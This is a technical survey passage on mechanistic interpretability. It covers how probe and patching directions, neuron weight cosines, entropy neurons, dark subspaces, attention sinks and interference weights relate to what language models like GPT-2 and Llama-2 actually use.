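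Most of the excess comes from the training objective. In the three-unit network, v and the whole state have the same effect, so comparing the sizes of their effects would not expose v. But if the objective always rewards a larger effect, the best direction is halfway between w₁ and w₂, rather than v or e₃. By the formula, that direction has (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08, times the effect of the whole state. The objective that produced the 140.7% direction also rewards ever larger shifts in the logit difference.

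Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in the last state before the output, directions learned with the usual cross-entropy objective had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. From the same starting directions, an objective that penalised the squared distance from the whole-state effect typically came within 3% of it. At earlier sites, the result depended on the target. Aiming for the effect of changing the whole input still overshot the whole-state effect at almost every kind of site, because a single site normally produces only part of the effect of changing the whole input. Aiming for the site's own whole-state effect brought the direction's effect close to that target.

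The residual-stream direction can still be correctly located even if its effect is inflated, because comparing it with the whole state tests only the size of the effect. The evidence for this direction comes from its overlap with the name-mover heads' queries and from the S-inhibition heads' outputs on ordinary sentences, and neither depends on the 140.7% figure. For the MLP direction, patching the whole state gives −8%, so the direction's entire 46.7% effect is excess.

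Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise, classify interventions by how they take a state outside its normal range. A departure from that range is harmless if behaviour doesn't respond to it, and pernicious if it changes behaviour by activating a hidden pathway. The three-unit network contains both. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5). Patching along e₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch is confined to the disconnected first unit. Patching along v gives (3, 2, 1), which makes the output depend on the second unit, which is zero on every ordinary input.

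This classification depends on the same boundary as the row-space test. Both patched states produce an output of 5, so the output alone can't distinguish either from an ordinary run on 5. In the version with a two-row output matrix, the ordinary run and the patch along e₃ both send (0, 5) to the next component. The patch along v sends (2, 1), which no ordinary input produces.

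## Neurons whose weights align with place, time or truth directions

Makelov and colleagues knew which matrices to compare with their residual-stream direction because patching had already shown which heads read it. Someone who has only trained a probe doesn't know which components to check. The simplest way to look for readers and writers is to compare the probe's direction with the weights of every neuron in the model. A neuron whose input weights align with the direction should respond to the signal, and one whose output weights align with it should write the signal. Each comparison is a single cosine, and researchers have used high cosines to argue that a model uses what a probe has found.

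### Place and time in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variance in coordinates on names left out of the probe's training data.

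A probe could be accurate even if the model contained no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might have only a separate direction for each country, and the probe could create the map by adding these up, weighting each by the country's latitude. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, the probe on the 70B model still did better than chance, but its error more than doubled. They considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, and they acknowledged that none of the probing results showed the model using them.

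Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Projecting the saved states onto these neurons' weights predicted place or time fairly well for every type of name in the data. One neuron in Llama-2 7B, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19), correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. These neurons' weights came from next-token prediction alone, so Gurnee and Tegmark called their existence "very strong evidence" that the model has learned the features and uses them.

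The paper's text gives neither the cosines nor a chance level, but chance can be estimated roughly. Llama-2 7B has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. The model has 352,256 neurons with three weight vectors each, which makes about a million vectors. If these were random, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.08, so a search whose best match was 0.1 would have found very little. Even a cosine of 0.2 would need checking against a probe trained on shuffled labels, because trained weights cluster in some directions, as the census of neuron pairs in GPT-2 small showed.

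A probe's weights are also better suited to finding neurons that read a feature than neurons that write it. Suppose a feature y adds y(1, 0) to a two-dimensional state and an unrelated signal n adds n(1, 0.1). The probe (1, −10) recovers y exactly because it cancels n. But a neuron that writes y along (1, 0) has a cosine of only about 0.1 with this probe, so a search by cosine could miss it. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so pulls the probe towards the writing direction, but how far depends on the strength of the penalty.

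In the first of two kinds of intervention, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 7B the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". They held neuron L19.3610 at a fixed value on every token, and repeated this with different values. Changing the value could change the predicted decade in all three cases. This is good evidence that the neuron's output can affect the dates the model predicts, but it doesn't test whether the neuron reads the probe's direction, because a neuron held at a fixed value doesn't respond to its input.

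They also set two place neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts where each change raised the loss most. For L20.7573, all ten were about climate, and in seven the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification. For another place neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. The time neurons are harder to interpret. For L18.9387, nine of the ten contexts involved predicting the title of a song or album, mostly after text that had already given the date. The neuron may help the model recall what came out in a given year, or it may respond to pop music of the early 1990s. The lists contain only the worst cases, without average losses or random neurons for comparison, so they don't show how specific any of these neurons is.

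### Board squares in an Othello model

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that a linear probe can recover the board if its labels distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. He then expressed the weights of individual neurons in terms of the probe's directions. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 appeared to detect that square C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held the player's own. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move when all three conditions hold.

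Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, did the same with a model of a 6×6 version of the game. One neuron's input weights matched F2 being empty, F3 holding an opponent's piece and F4 holding the player's own, and its output weights pointed towards F2 being a legal move. A neuron whose input and output weights match a rule of the game is more convincing than a single high cosine. A few examples don't show how much of the computation works this way, although *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* also reports evidence that the model works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. A pattern of weights alone also doesn't rule out chance. With two directions for each of 64 squares, a random vector in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.12 with the direction it matched best.

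The best measured comparison in this model involves attention heads. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) multiplied the embedding of each move by the value and output matrices of each first-layer head, which gives what the head writes when it attends to that move. They compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. For the best-matching head, the cosine averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. The standard deviation for random directions is 0.044, so this average is about 20 standard deviations from zero, too far to be explained by picking the best of eight heads. The negative sign is expected, since a square that someone has played on is no longer empty.

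Results from activations and interventions are consistent with the weights here. The probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% after it. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the residual stream to change one square, and checked whether the model's predictions were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, making an occupied square empty reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Changing a disc's colour reduced it from 2.72 to 0.10.

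The cosine identifies components that write along the direction, and the intervention shows that later components respond to it. Neither tests whether a particular neuron responds to the direction. OthelloGPT also offers unusually favourable conditions for analysis from the weights. Each square has its own token, so each head has one fixed output per move. The heads' attention patterns also hardly change from game to game. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that their average variance over 200 games is 0.0007. In a language model, attention depends on the text, so the weights alone determine much less of the computation.

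### A graded test with true and false statements

None of these studies measured whether neurons with higher cosines respond more strongly to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this in four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. They studied self-repair, in which later components appear to compensate for the loss of an earlier one, as the backup heads do on the name task. They argue that the later components already respond to the earlier one in the unmodified model, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that removing the earlier one only makes this response visible.

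The models classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same subject and wording but a different attribute. Ahmad and colleagues measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the words for the correct answer minus that of the words for the wrong one. They kept only pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

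Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons, one in Llama-3-8B and two in each of the other models, because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. Replacing these activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin, so the core neurons helped cause the model's answer as well as correlating with it.

Instead of deleting the core, they changed its signal by degrees. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

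a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, with m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, and at λ = 0 it doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on the false partner. Then m = 1, Δ = −6 and a(λ) = 1 + 3λ, so λ = 0.5 gives an activation of 2.5. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −1/3, which slightly reverses the signal instead of removing it. This λ would be different for another pair of statements, so ordinary ablation changes each example by a different amount.

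Ahmad and colleagues measured how a later neuron or other direction r contributes to the verdict at each λ. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core's signal had undergone the mirror-image change, and recorded how much the margin fell. They call this fall E_r. A positive E_r means that r supports the correct verdict and a negative one that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results fitted a straight line:

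E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept, own_r, is r's contribution from information that doesn't come from the core. It can differ between true and false statements. The slope, γ_r, is r's response to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at λ = ±0.5. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the range of the response. Since λ = ±0.5 lies between the fitted points, the result shows the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

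### Comparing cosines with slopes

The static measure compares the vector w_c that a core neuron writes with each vector v along which r reads. The MLP neurons in these models have two input vectors, because each neuron multiplies two responses to the stream together. Ahmad and colleagues take the largest absolute cosine over the input vectors and over the core neurons in earlier layers, after folding in the gains of the normalisation:

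a_r = max |cos(v, w_c)|, z_r = (a_r − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity, calculated for 2,000 randomly chosen readers in r's layer. This baseline is harder to beat than random orientation, as is Wang's comparison of each head pair with other trained pairs.

The test covered 81 directions that come after a core neuron. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or singular directions. Across all 81, with ranks computed within each model, z_r had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope.

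| Model | Core neurons | Margin lost when the core has its partner's activations | Later directions | Rank correlation of z_r with slope size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 0.555 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 0.729 |

Randomly re-pairing scores and slopes gave a correlation this high in fewer than 1% of trials for every model. This is some evidence that cosine indicates use, at least for these directions. Standardising the cosines has little effect on the ranking, since using raw cosines changes each correlation by at most 0.015, but it shows whether a given cosine is unusual for the layer.

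A short calculation shows why the correlation can't be perfect. Let s be the change in r's activation per unit of input along v, and d the change in the verdict margin per unit of r's activation. The core's activations on the two statements differ by −λΔ. Along the direct path from the core to r, the slope is therefore approximately

γ_r ≈ −d · s · (v·w_c) · Δ

The cosine measures only the angle between v and w_c, so two readers with the same cosine can have very different slopes if one influences the verdict more or is more sensitive to its input.

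### The slope and the ordinary effect

The score z_r also correlates with the size of r's effect in the unmodified model (rank correlation 0.68 to 0.86, depending on the model), about as strongly as it does with the slope. The effect and the slope are hard to separate because the effect at λ = 1 is own_r + γ_r, so any score that tracks one will tend to track the other.

Ahmad and colleagues refitted the slopes using only λ = 0 and λ = −1, which excludes the data from unmodified runs. The correlations then ranged from 0.43 to 0.83. This rules out shared measurements as the cause of the correlations. The two quantities are still connected, though, because the ordinary effect equals the intercept plus the slope if the line is accurate.

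In the calculation above, both own_r and γ_r contain the factor d, r's influence on the verdict. A neuron that specialises in truth might read strongly from the truth-related part of the stream and have a large influence on the answer. High cosines would then go with large slopes even if variation in v·w_c explained little. A partial correlation that held the size of own_r fixed would help distinguish these explanations. Ahmad and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the weights predict how strongly a direction is involved, not that they encode the slope by itself.

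### Readers that oppose the signal

Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 16 reinforced the core and 52 opposed it, so the assumption that a reader passes a truth signal on would have been wrong for about three-quarters of them.

Gemma's neuron L38.n7088, for example, promotes the word "wrong". Summed over true and false statements, its contribution to the correct verdict is −2.1 in the unmodified model, so it evidently promotes "wrong" more when the statement is true. Inverting the core's signal changes the contribution to +1.1. The neuron therefore depends on the core, but in the unmodified model it works against the verdict that the core supports.

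The score can't show this because it uses absolute cosines, and keeping the sign would help only partly. The weights give the sign of v·w_c, and the unembedding gives the sign of r's direct effect on the words "true" and "false". But an MLP neuron in these models multiplies its two responses, so the sign of the response to one input vector can depend on the current value of the other. Determining that sign requires at least an ordinary run of the model.

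Gurnee and Tegmark's search may find a neuron that reads along a place or time direction but suppresses the corresponding answer. Such a neuron would still be evidence that the model uses the direction, but it wouldn't show that the direction helps the model give the right place or date.

### Directions that cannot receive the signal

The test also included 16 directions that no core neuron can affect, because they lie in the same layer as the first core or earlier. Some have very high scores, such as L22.n4538 in Qwen (z = 14.1) and L19.n11056 in Mistral (z = 10.1). The slopes for these two are 68 and 166 times smaller than the trend among later directions predicts. Of the 16 directions, 13 fall below the trend line.

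Both neurons sit in the same layer as a core, so they can't be reading its output. Their scores are probably high because they read a truth-related direction that earlier layers had already written, and the core then writes more along the same direction. A cosine can therefore identify a reader of a shared direction without identifying which component supplies the signal. This matters less for a probe, which isn't used to identify a writer. But finding one neuron that writes along a direction and another that reads along it doesn't establish a connection between the two.

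L22.n4538 is also relevant to the worry about specialised neurons. It aligns strongly, but its effect on the verdict in the unmodified model is only about −0.03 for each class. Strong alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a large influence, which makes it more likely that the later directions really depend on the core. However, the evidence from this control is uneven across models. All ten directions in Mistral fall below the trend, but only three of the six in Qwen do, and the table of controls has none from Llama or Gemma.

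A non-zero slope doesn't prove that a neuron reads the core. One of the Qwen directions, L22.n9609, can't receive anything from the core, and its activation didn't change when the core's signal did. Yet its slope is 0.054, compared with a median of 0.029 for the MLP neurons that come after a core. Its influence on the verdict must have changed because the intervention altered later components. Some of the 68 reliable slopes may partly reflect the same effect, so the slope is an imperfect standard for judging the cosine, although it is better evidence.

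### Signals that travel through attention

The score covers only the direct path from the core's output to a reader's values or MLP inputs. It misses any effect a core neuron has on what a later head attends to, or through intermediate components. It also misses effects through the final normalisation, although Ahmad and colleagues estimate that these explain at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

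Their experiment with GPT-2 small on the name task shows how much the choice of path can matter. They took two name-mover heads, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Of the ten heads from the known circuit that lie in later layers, seven had reliable, roughly linear responses, and all seven opposed the core. This fits the explanation of self-repair, since weakening the core would reduce the later heads' opposition and hide part of the damage.

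For heads, the query composition scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with slope size, while the key and value scores had correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. A search limited to the value path would have missed this relationship. The result makes sense because name-mover heads write at the last word, where later heads form the queries that determine which name those heads attend to. With only ten heads the estimate is uncertain, but the query correlation remains significant after correcting for the three channels tried (p = 0.017).

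The remaining negative name-mover head, L11H10, illustrates the problem of indirect paths. Its response to the core was nonlinear. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, a head between it and the core, the response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, because L10H7 had been offsetting much of the change. Excluding L11H10 raised the correlation for queries to 0.92, as expected if the composition score describes only direct connections.

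### Directions chosen for their vocabulary

Ahmad and colleagues selected their test directions by the tokens each one promotes or suppresses most, which they found by multiplying the direction's output vector by the unembedding. A direction was eligible only if these tokens included a word related to truth or falsity, in English or another language. They fixed the selection before intervening on the core, so they couldn't have chosen directions based on how well the slopes fitted the theory.

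The selection still limits what the correlation can show. Every direction in the test writes words related to the answer, so each could directly influence the verdict, which makes a negligible d in the slope formula less likely. A neuron that reads the core equally well but writes unrelated words could have a high z_r and a slope near zero, but the test would have excluded it. The ratio of 52 opposing directions to 16 reinforcing ones also depends on the selection, as Ahmad and colleagues note.

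There were also many candidates. In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions had suitable vocabulary, and only 16 of the directions tested there come after a core neuron. The researchers call their Qwen catalogue a representative sample, but so few directions are weak evidence about the rest.

The 2,000 random readers in each layer provide a baseline for the cosine, but nobody measured their slopes. Measuring the slopes of a few hundred, chosen to cover the full range of z_r, would show how often a high-scoring reader responds when vocabulary isn't used to choose the readers. Someone who has trained a probe for latitude or release date and wants to know which neurons use it is in the same situation.

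## Signals that the output matrix barely reads

A search by cosine keeps the components that align strongly with a learned direction and discards the rest. This search may miss other ways the network depends on the direction, even though a matrix that barely responds to a direction can't pass much of it on. Two studies from 2024 found such cases among directions that the unembedding hardly reads. Components write large vectors along these directions, and removing the vectors changes the model's confidence or disrupts its attention.

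### An approximate null space

The unembedding W_U of GPT-2 small has 50,257 rows, one for each token, and 768 columns. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that its singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction, and they treated the last twelve directions as an approximate null space. The shape of W_U doesn't force this drop, because a matrix with more rows than columns can have a substantial gain in every direction.

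All twelve directions still have a row-space overlap of 1 unless these gains are exactly zero, but their gain-weighted overlap is close to 0, which seems to rule out any influence on the prediction. The result depends slightly on how W_U is prepared. Stolfo and colleagues first subtracted the average row from W_U, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without this step, a direction that raises all logits equally would count as read.

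They suspect dropout helps create this space. Dropout switches off random coordinates during training, which rewards a model for storing information redundantly. Of two versions of Pythia-160m that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest.

### Neurons that write into it

Some neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer have unusually large output weights but don't promote particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by computing the cosine between a neuron's output weights and each token's row of W_U, then taking the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron pushes all logits by about the same amount, or hardly at all. Training penalised large weights, so weights this large would probably have shrunk if they did nothing. Earlier researchers had called them entropy neurons,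 after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in the approximate null space. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with ρ, the length of the part of a neuron's output weight vector w that lies in this space, divided by the length of w. The square of ρ is the gain-weighted overlap for writing, which has a chance level of 12/768, or 0.016. In Llama-2 7B they used the last 40 of 4,096 directions, for a chance level of 0.010, and again found a distinct group of neurons that write mainly to the space those directions span.

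One experiment tested what these neurons do by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and measuring the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. The measurement was then repeated with the final normalisation's scale σ held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct contribution through W_U. Fixing σ made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

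This reduction was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the entropy neurons' effect is direct even though they write to the approximate null space.

### How rescaling flattens the output

A four-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let the final stream be x = (4, 2, 2, 1), and let each of four tokens read one coordinate, with gains of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.01. For simplicity, the normalisation is RMSNorm, which Llama models use. It divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, σ, and doesn't subtract their mean. The length of x is 5, so σ = 5/√4 = 2.5. A neuron adds Δ = (0, 0, 0, 4), which raises the length to 7 and σ to 3.5.

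| Case | Logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 2, 0.004 | 0.776 |
| With the neuron, σ held at 2.5 | 4, 2, 2, 0.02 | 0.776 |
| With the neuron, σ = 3.5 | 2.86, 1.43, 1.43, 0.014 | 0.650 |

The neuron writes only along the fourth axis, whose gain-weighted overlap with the unembedding is about 0.000005, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. It still lowers the first token's probability by 0.126, because it increases σ, which shrinks all the other coordinates. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Similarly, ablating entropy neurons in Llama-2 7B changed the entropy but had little effect on which token ranked first.

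The neuron's weights do not determine the direction of this effect. The new squared length is

‖x + Δ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·Δ + ‖Δ‖²

If the fourth coordinate had started at −5 instead of 1, the same Δ would have reduced the length from 7 to 5 and made the prediction more confident. Predicting whether Δ raises or lowers confidence therefore requires the recorded stream as well as the weights.

The same reasoning gives a check for a learned subspace V. Let s = ‖Vᵀx‖²/‖x‖² be the share of the stream's squared length that lies in V. Removing that part multiplies everything a reader receives from the rest of the stream by 1/√(1 − s). In the example, when the neuron is active, the fourth axis has s = 25/49, so removing it would multiply the other coordinates by 1.43. The share of variance cannot replace s, because a large component that is the same on every input has no variance but still contributes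 to σ.

This check, computed at the final layer, would have detected the effect on confidence if the neurons supply a noticeable part of the stream's length. From the weights alone, the warning sign is a large output norm combined with a high ρ. Neither of the standard overlaps with W_U would have indicated the effect.

### When the neurons act

Stolfo and colleagues studied one entropy neuron of GPT-2 small, L11.2378, on ordinary text. They capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly raises the loss where the model's prediction is correct and prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong.

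The neuron's influence is strongest during induction. They repeated 100 tokens of web text and capped the neuron's activation in the second copy at its average in the first. This reduced the entropy in the second copy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally suppresses much of the confidence that repeated text produces. When they forced the induction head L5H1 to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Induction heads therefore affect the prediction partly through a neuron whose direct connection to the logits is close to zero.

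### The same weights without normalisation

If the effect depends on σ, it should disappear in a model that doesn't divide by σ. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. On filtered text, the finished models' losses were only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's.

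In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after this change. They kept their large norms and low logit variance, and the approximate null space barely changed. Averaging out all three reduced the original model's entropy by over 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, it changed neither. Fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons, but didn't disable them. These results strongly confirm the mechanism and show that neurons with the same static signature can differ in whether they have an effect.

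Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL, ablating the three neurons had the opposite effect on confidence from the one seen in the smaller models. The sign's dependence on x could explain this, but they did not test it. The models without normalisation are also overconfident, and the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of the change. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 small that kept its normalisation, ablating three entropy neurons reproduced the entropy of the version without normalisation, but a loss gap of 0.06 nats remained.

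The scale σ also matters for components other than entropy neurons. Researchers often estimate a head's effect on the logits by multiplying its output by W_U and holding σ fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the exact change in the logits when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed σ. The average error across the heads of GPT-2 small was 49% of the average effect, but it was zero without normalisation.

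The exact calculation can be done without rerunning the network, using only W_U, the recorded final stream and the head's recorded output. It is a practical correction to virtual weights into the unembedding, but it doesn't cover effects that reach the logits through later components.

Two later studies used the static signature to find entropy neurons in other models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms and kept the ten with the lowest logit variance. The selections from base models and their post-trained versions overlapped heavily, and the paper suggests that entropy neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. This doesn't follow, because the comparison covers only weights, and neurons with the same output weights could have different activations. The procedure also returns ten neurons from any model, whether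 or not they work through σ.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected neurons by logit variance and ρ, and ablated them on questions where the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised. This made models switch between the prompt's answer and the memorised one more than ablating 100 random sets of neurons did. Multiplying all logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks first, so these neurons probably do something besides rescaling the logits.

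### A signal for later attention heads

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. It examined the same weakly read part of the stream in earlier layers, where heads and MLP layers can still read it. It set a wider boundary, at the 5% of directions with the smallest gains in the unembedding, and called these directions dark. The 13B model has 256 of them, out of 5,120 directions.

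Projecting the weight matrices of heads and MLP layers onto the unembedding's singular directions showed that these components differ greatly in where they read and write. Some write mostly into the dark subspace. One possible explanation was that those components are useless and training had moved their output where it would not interfere. To test this, Cancedda removed parts of each MLP layer's output in turn and measured the loss on 405 English prompts.

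In the 13B model, filtering layers 0 and 3 did far more damage than filtering any other layer. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last, dark 5% of directions, so the model depends on that layer's dark output. Layer 0's output matrix also has large weights in the dark subspace, but the loss began to fall steadily once the filter kept about the 40% of directions with the largest gain. A high writing overlap with the dark subspace therefore indicated that a component could write there, but not that the model depended on what it wrote there.

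Layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding barely reads. Later heads use this token as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to attend somewhere, and in many models it attends to the first token. The information it copies from there should disturb the prediction as little as possible, which would explain why the vector lies in those directions. Components in the last few layers erase the vector before the output.

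Cancedda checked this explanation by exchanging the filtered-out parts between prompts instead of deleting them. The first token's state is the same in every prompt because nothing precedes it, so the exchange changes every position except the sink. The sharp improvement from restoring the dark 5% then disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda deleted the parts at the first token alone. This is good evidence that the sink is the main reason dark signals matter. However, the exchange would miss a dark component that has the same value at every position and acts by raising σ, because each position would get back the same value it lost.

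The importance of these directions was almost the reverse of what one would predict from the unembedding. When Cancedda kept the dark 5% and removed the next 25% of directions after layer 12 of the 13B model, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74, although all the removed directions have larger gains in the unembedding than the dark ones that stayed. To conclude that nothing reads a learned subspace, one would have to compare it separately with the unembedding, every later MLP layer, and the queries, keys and values of every later head.

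The gain-weighted overlap with each later head's keys, computed using W_QK, is the static check most likely to catch an attention sink. The share of variance can miss a sink because the first token's vector is the same in every text, so its variance across texts is zero. The vector does raise the average squared length over all positions. If it is ten times as long as each of the others in a 512-token text, it contributes 100/611, or 16%, of the total squared length. Dropping the first token from the sample as an outlier would remove this evidence.

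Cancedda's results come only from Llama-2, and one can't assume that the dark subspace has the same function in models that handle attention sinks differently. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 medium reaches a length of about 3,600 with normalisation but stays between 300 and 500 without it. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so a sink doesn't require an exceptionally long vector. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned sink built into each head, and they show neither attention sinks on real tokens nor extreme first-token vectors.

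### Large coordinates with tiny gains

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few coordinates of the residual stream are very large on almost every token in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3, and called them residual sinks. The learned normalisation gain γ on such a coordinate is often tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. γ should be folded into the matrices that read the stream, but this makes their weights on that coordinate so small that they appear to barely read it.

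Suppose one coordinate holds 90% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional stream. After division by σ its value is about 61, which a gain of 0.006 reduces to 0.36. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.32, so the large one contributes about as much as any of them. But if it were removed before the division, the others would be 3.2 times as large. The check on squared length would detect this coordinate because its s is 0.9. The variance share might also reveal it if it fluctuates, but not if it is constant.

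To see whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. When they replaced each normalisation with a function that treats every coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73 and the final loss rose by 0.26. That model trained stably only at about a ninth of the original learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. Capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006.

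Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation with little harm to performance, but they started from trained models and fine-tuned them to compensate. The two results are compatible if the rescaling matters mostly during training or if fine-tuning can replace it. Qiu and colleagues also provided a substitute for the rescaling by adding a small learned gate after each normalisation. In a model that already had gates on its attention heads, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. A model apparently relies less on huge coordinates when it has an explicit way to rescale its state.

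In another variant, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the stream by a learned vector just before each normalisation. The largest activation fell to 640 and the loss improved by 0.003, because the model could enlarge a coordinate at that point instead of carrying it through the stream at full size. For such a model, s computed on the raw stream would be too low, so x has to be multiplied by the learned vector before s is computed.

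## Large virtual weights without effect in a one-layer model

GPT-2's entropy neurons affect the prediction although their direct connection to the logits is close to zero. Conversely, two parts of a network can have a strong connection in the weights that contributes nothing useful to its predictions. If we look for the readers of a learned subspace by ranking virtual weights (products of writing and reading weights through the residual stream), the top of the ranking may therefore contain connections that the network never uses, or would do better without. Researchers at Anthropic call these interference weights.

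### Why a narrow stream creates unintended connections

Networks appear to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than their hidden states have dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, works because only a few features are active at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition also affects the connections between features.

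Suppose three features should each switch on one matching target, but the stream between them has only two dimensions. The network can space three unit directions 120 degrees apart and use each for both writing and reading. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own target and cos 120° = −0.5 to the other two, which makes nine connections when the task needs only three. When one feature is active, the wrong targets receive −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active, each of their targets receives only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

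The problem persists in higher dimensions. For n unit directions in d dimensions, the squared dot product between two different directions averages at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square dot product is therefore at least about 0.06. If the unintended products are normally distributed with that typical size, a useful connection with a strength of 0.1 would rank below about 200 unintended ones from the same feature.

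Olah and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a known table of connections between 128 features through a 16-dimensional bottleneck. The sizes of real and interference weights overlapped, so no cut-off on size could separate them. In a simpler version, they trained two networks from different random starting points. The real weights agreed between the two networks, while the interference weights were independent. Olah and colleagues call all these results very preliminary.

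They also consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal network without the bottleneck. The second depends on whether removing a weight makes the loss worse. This one is easier to apply to a real model, whose ideal weights are unknown, and it also allows an accidental overlap to be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap reinforces the signal.

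### A one-layer model written out as virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights don't need to be corrected for a scale that changes with the input.

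Individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 sparse features. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the team added the error back at each position, which makes the modified model's output identical to the original's.

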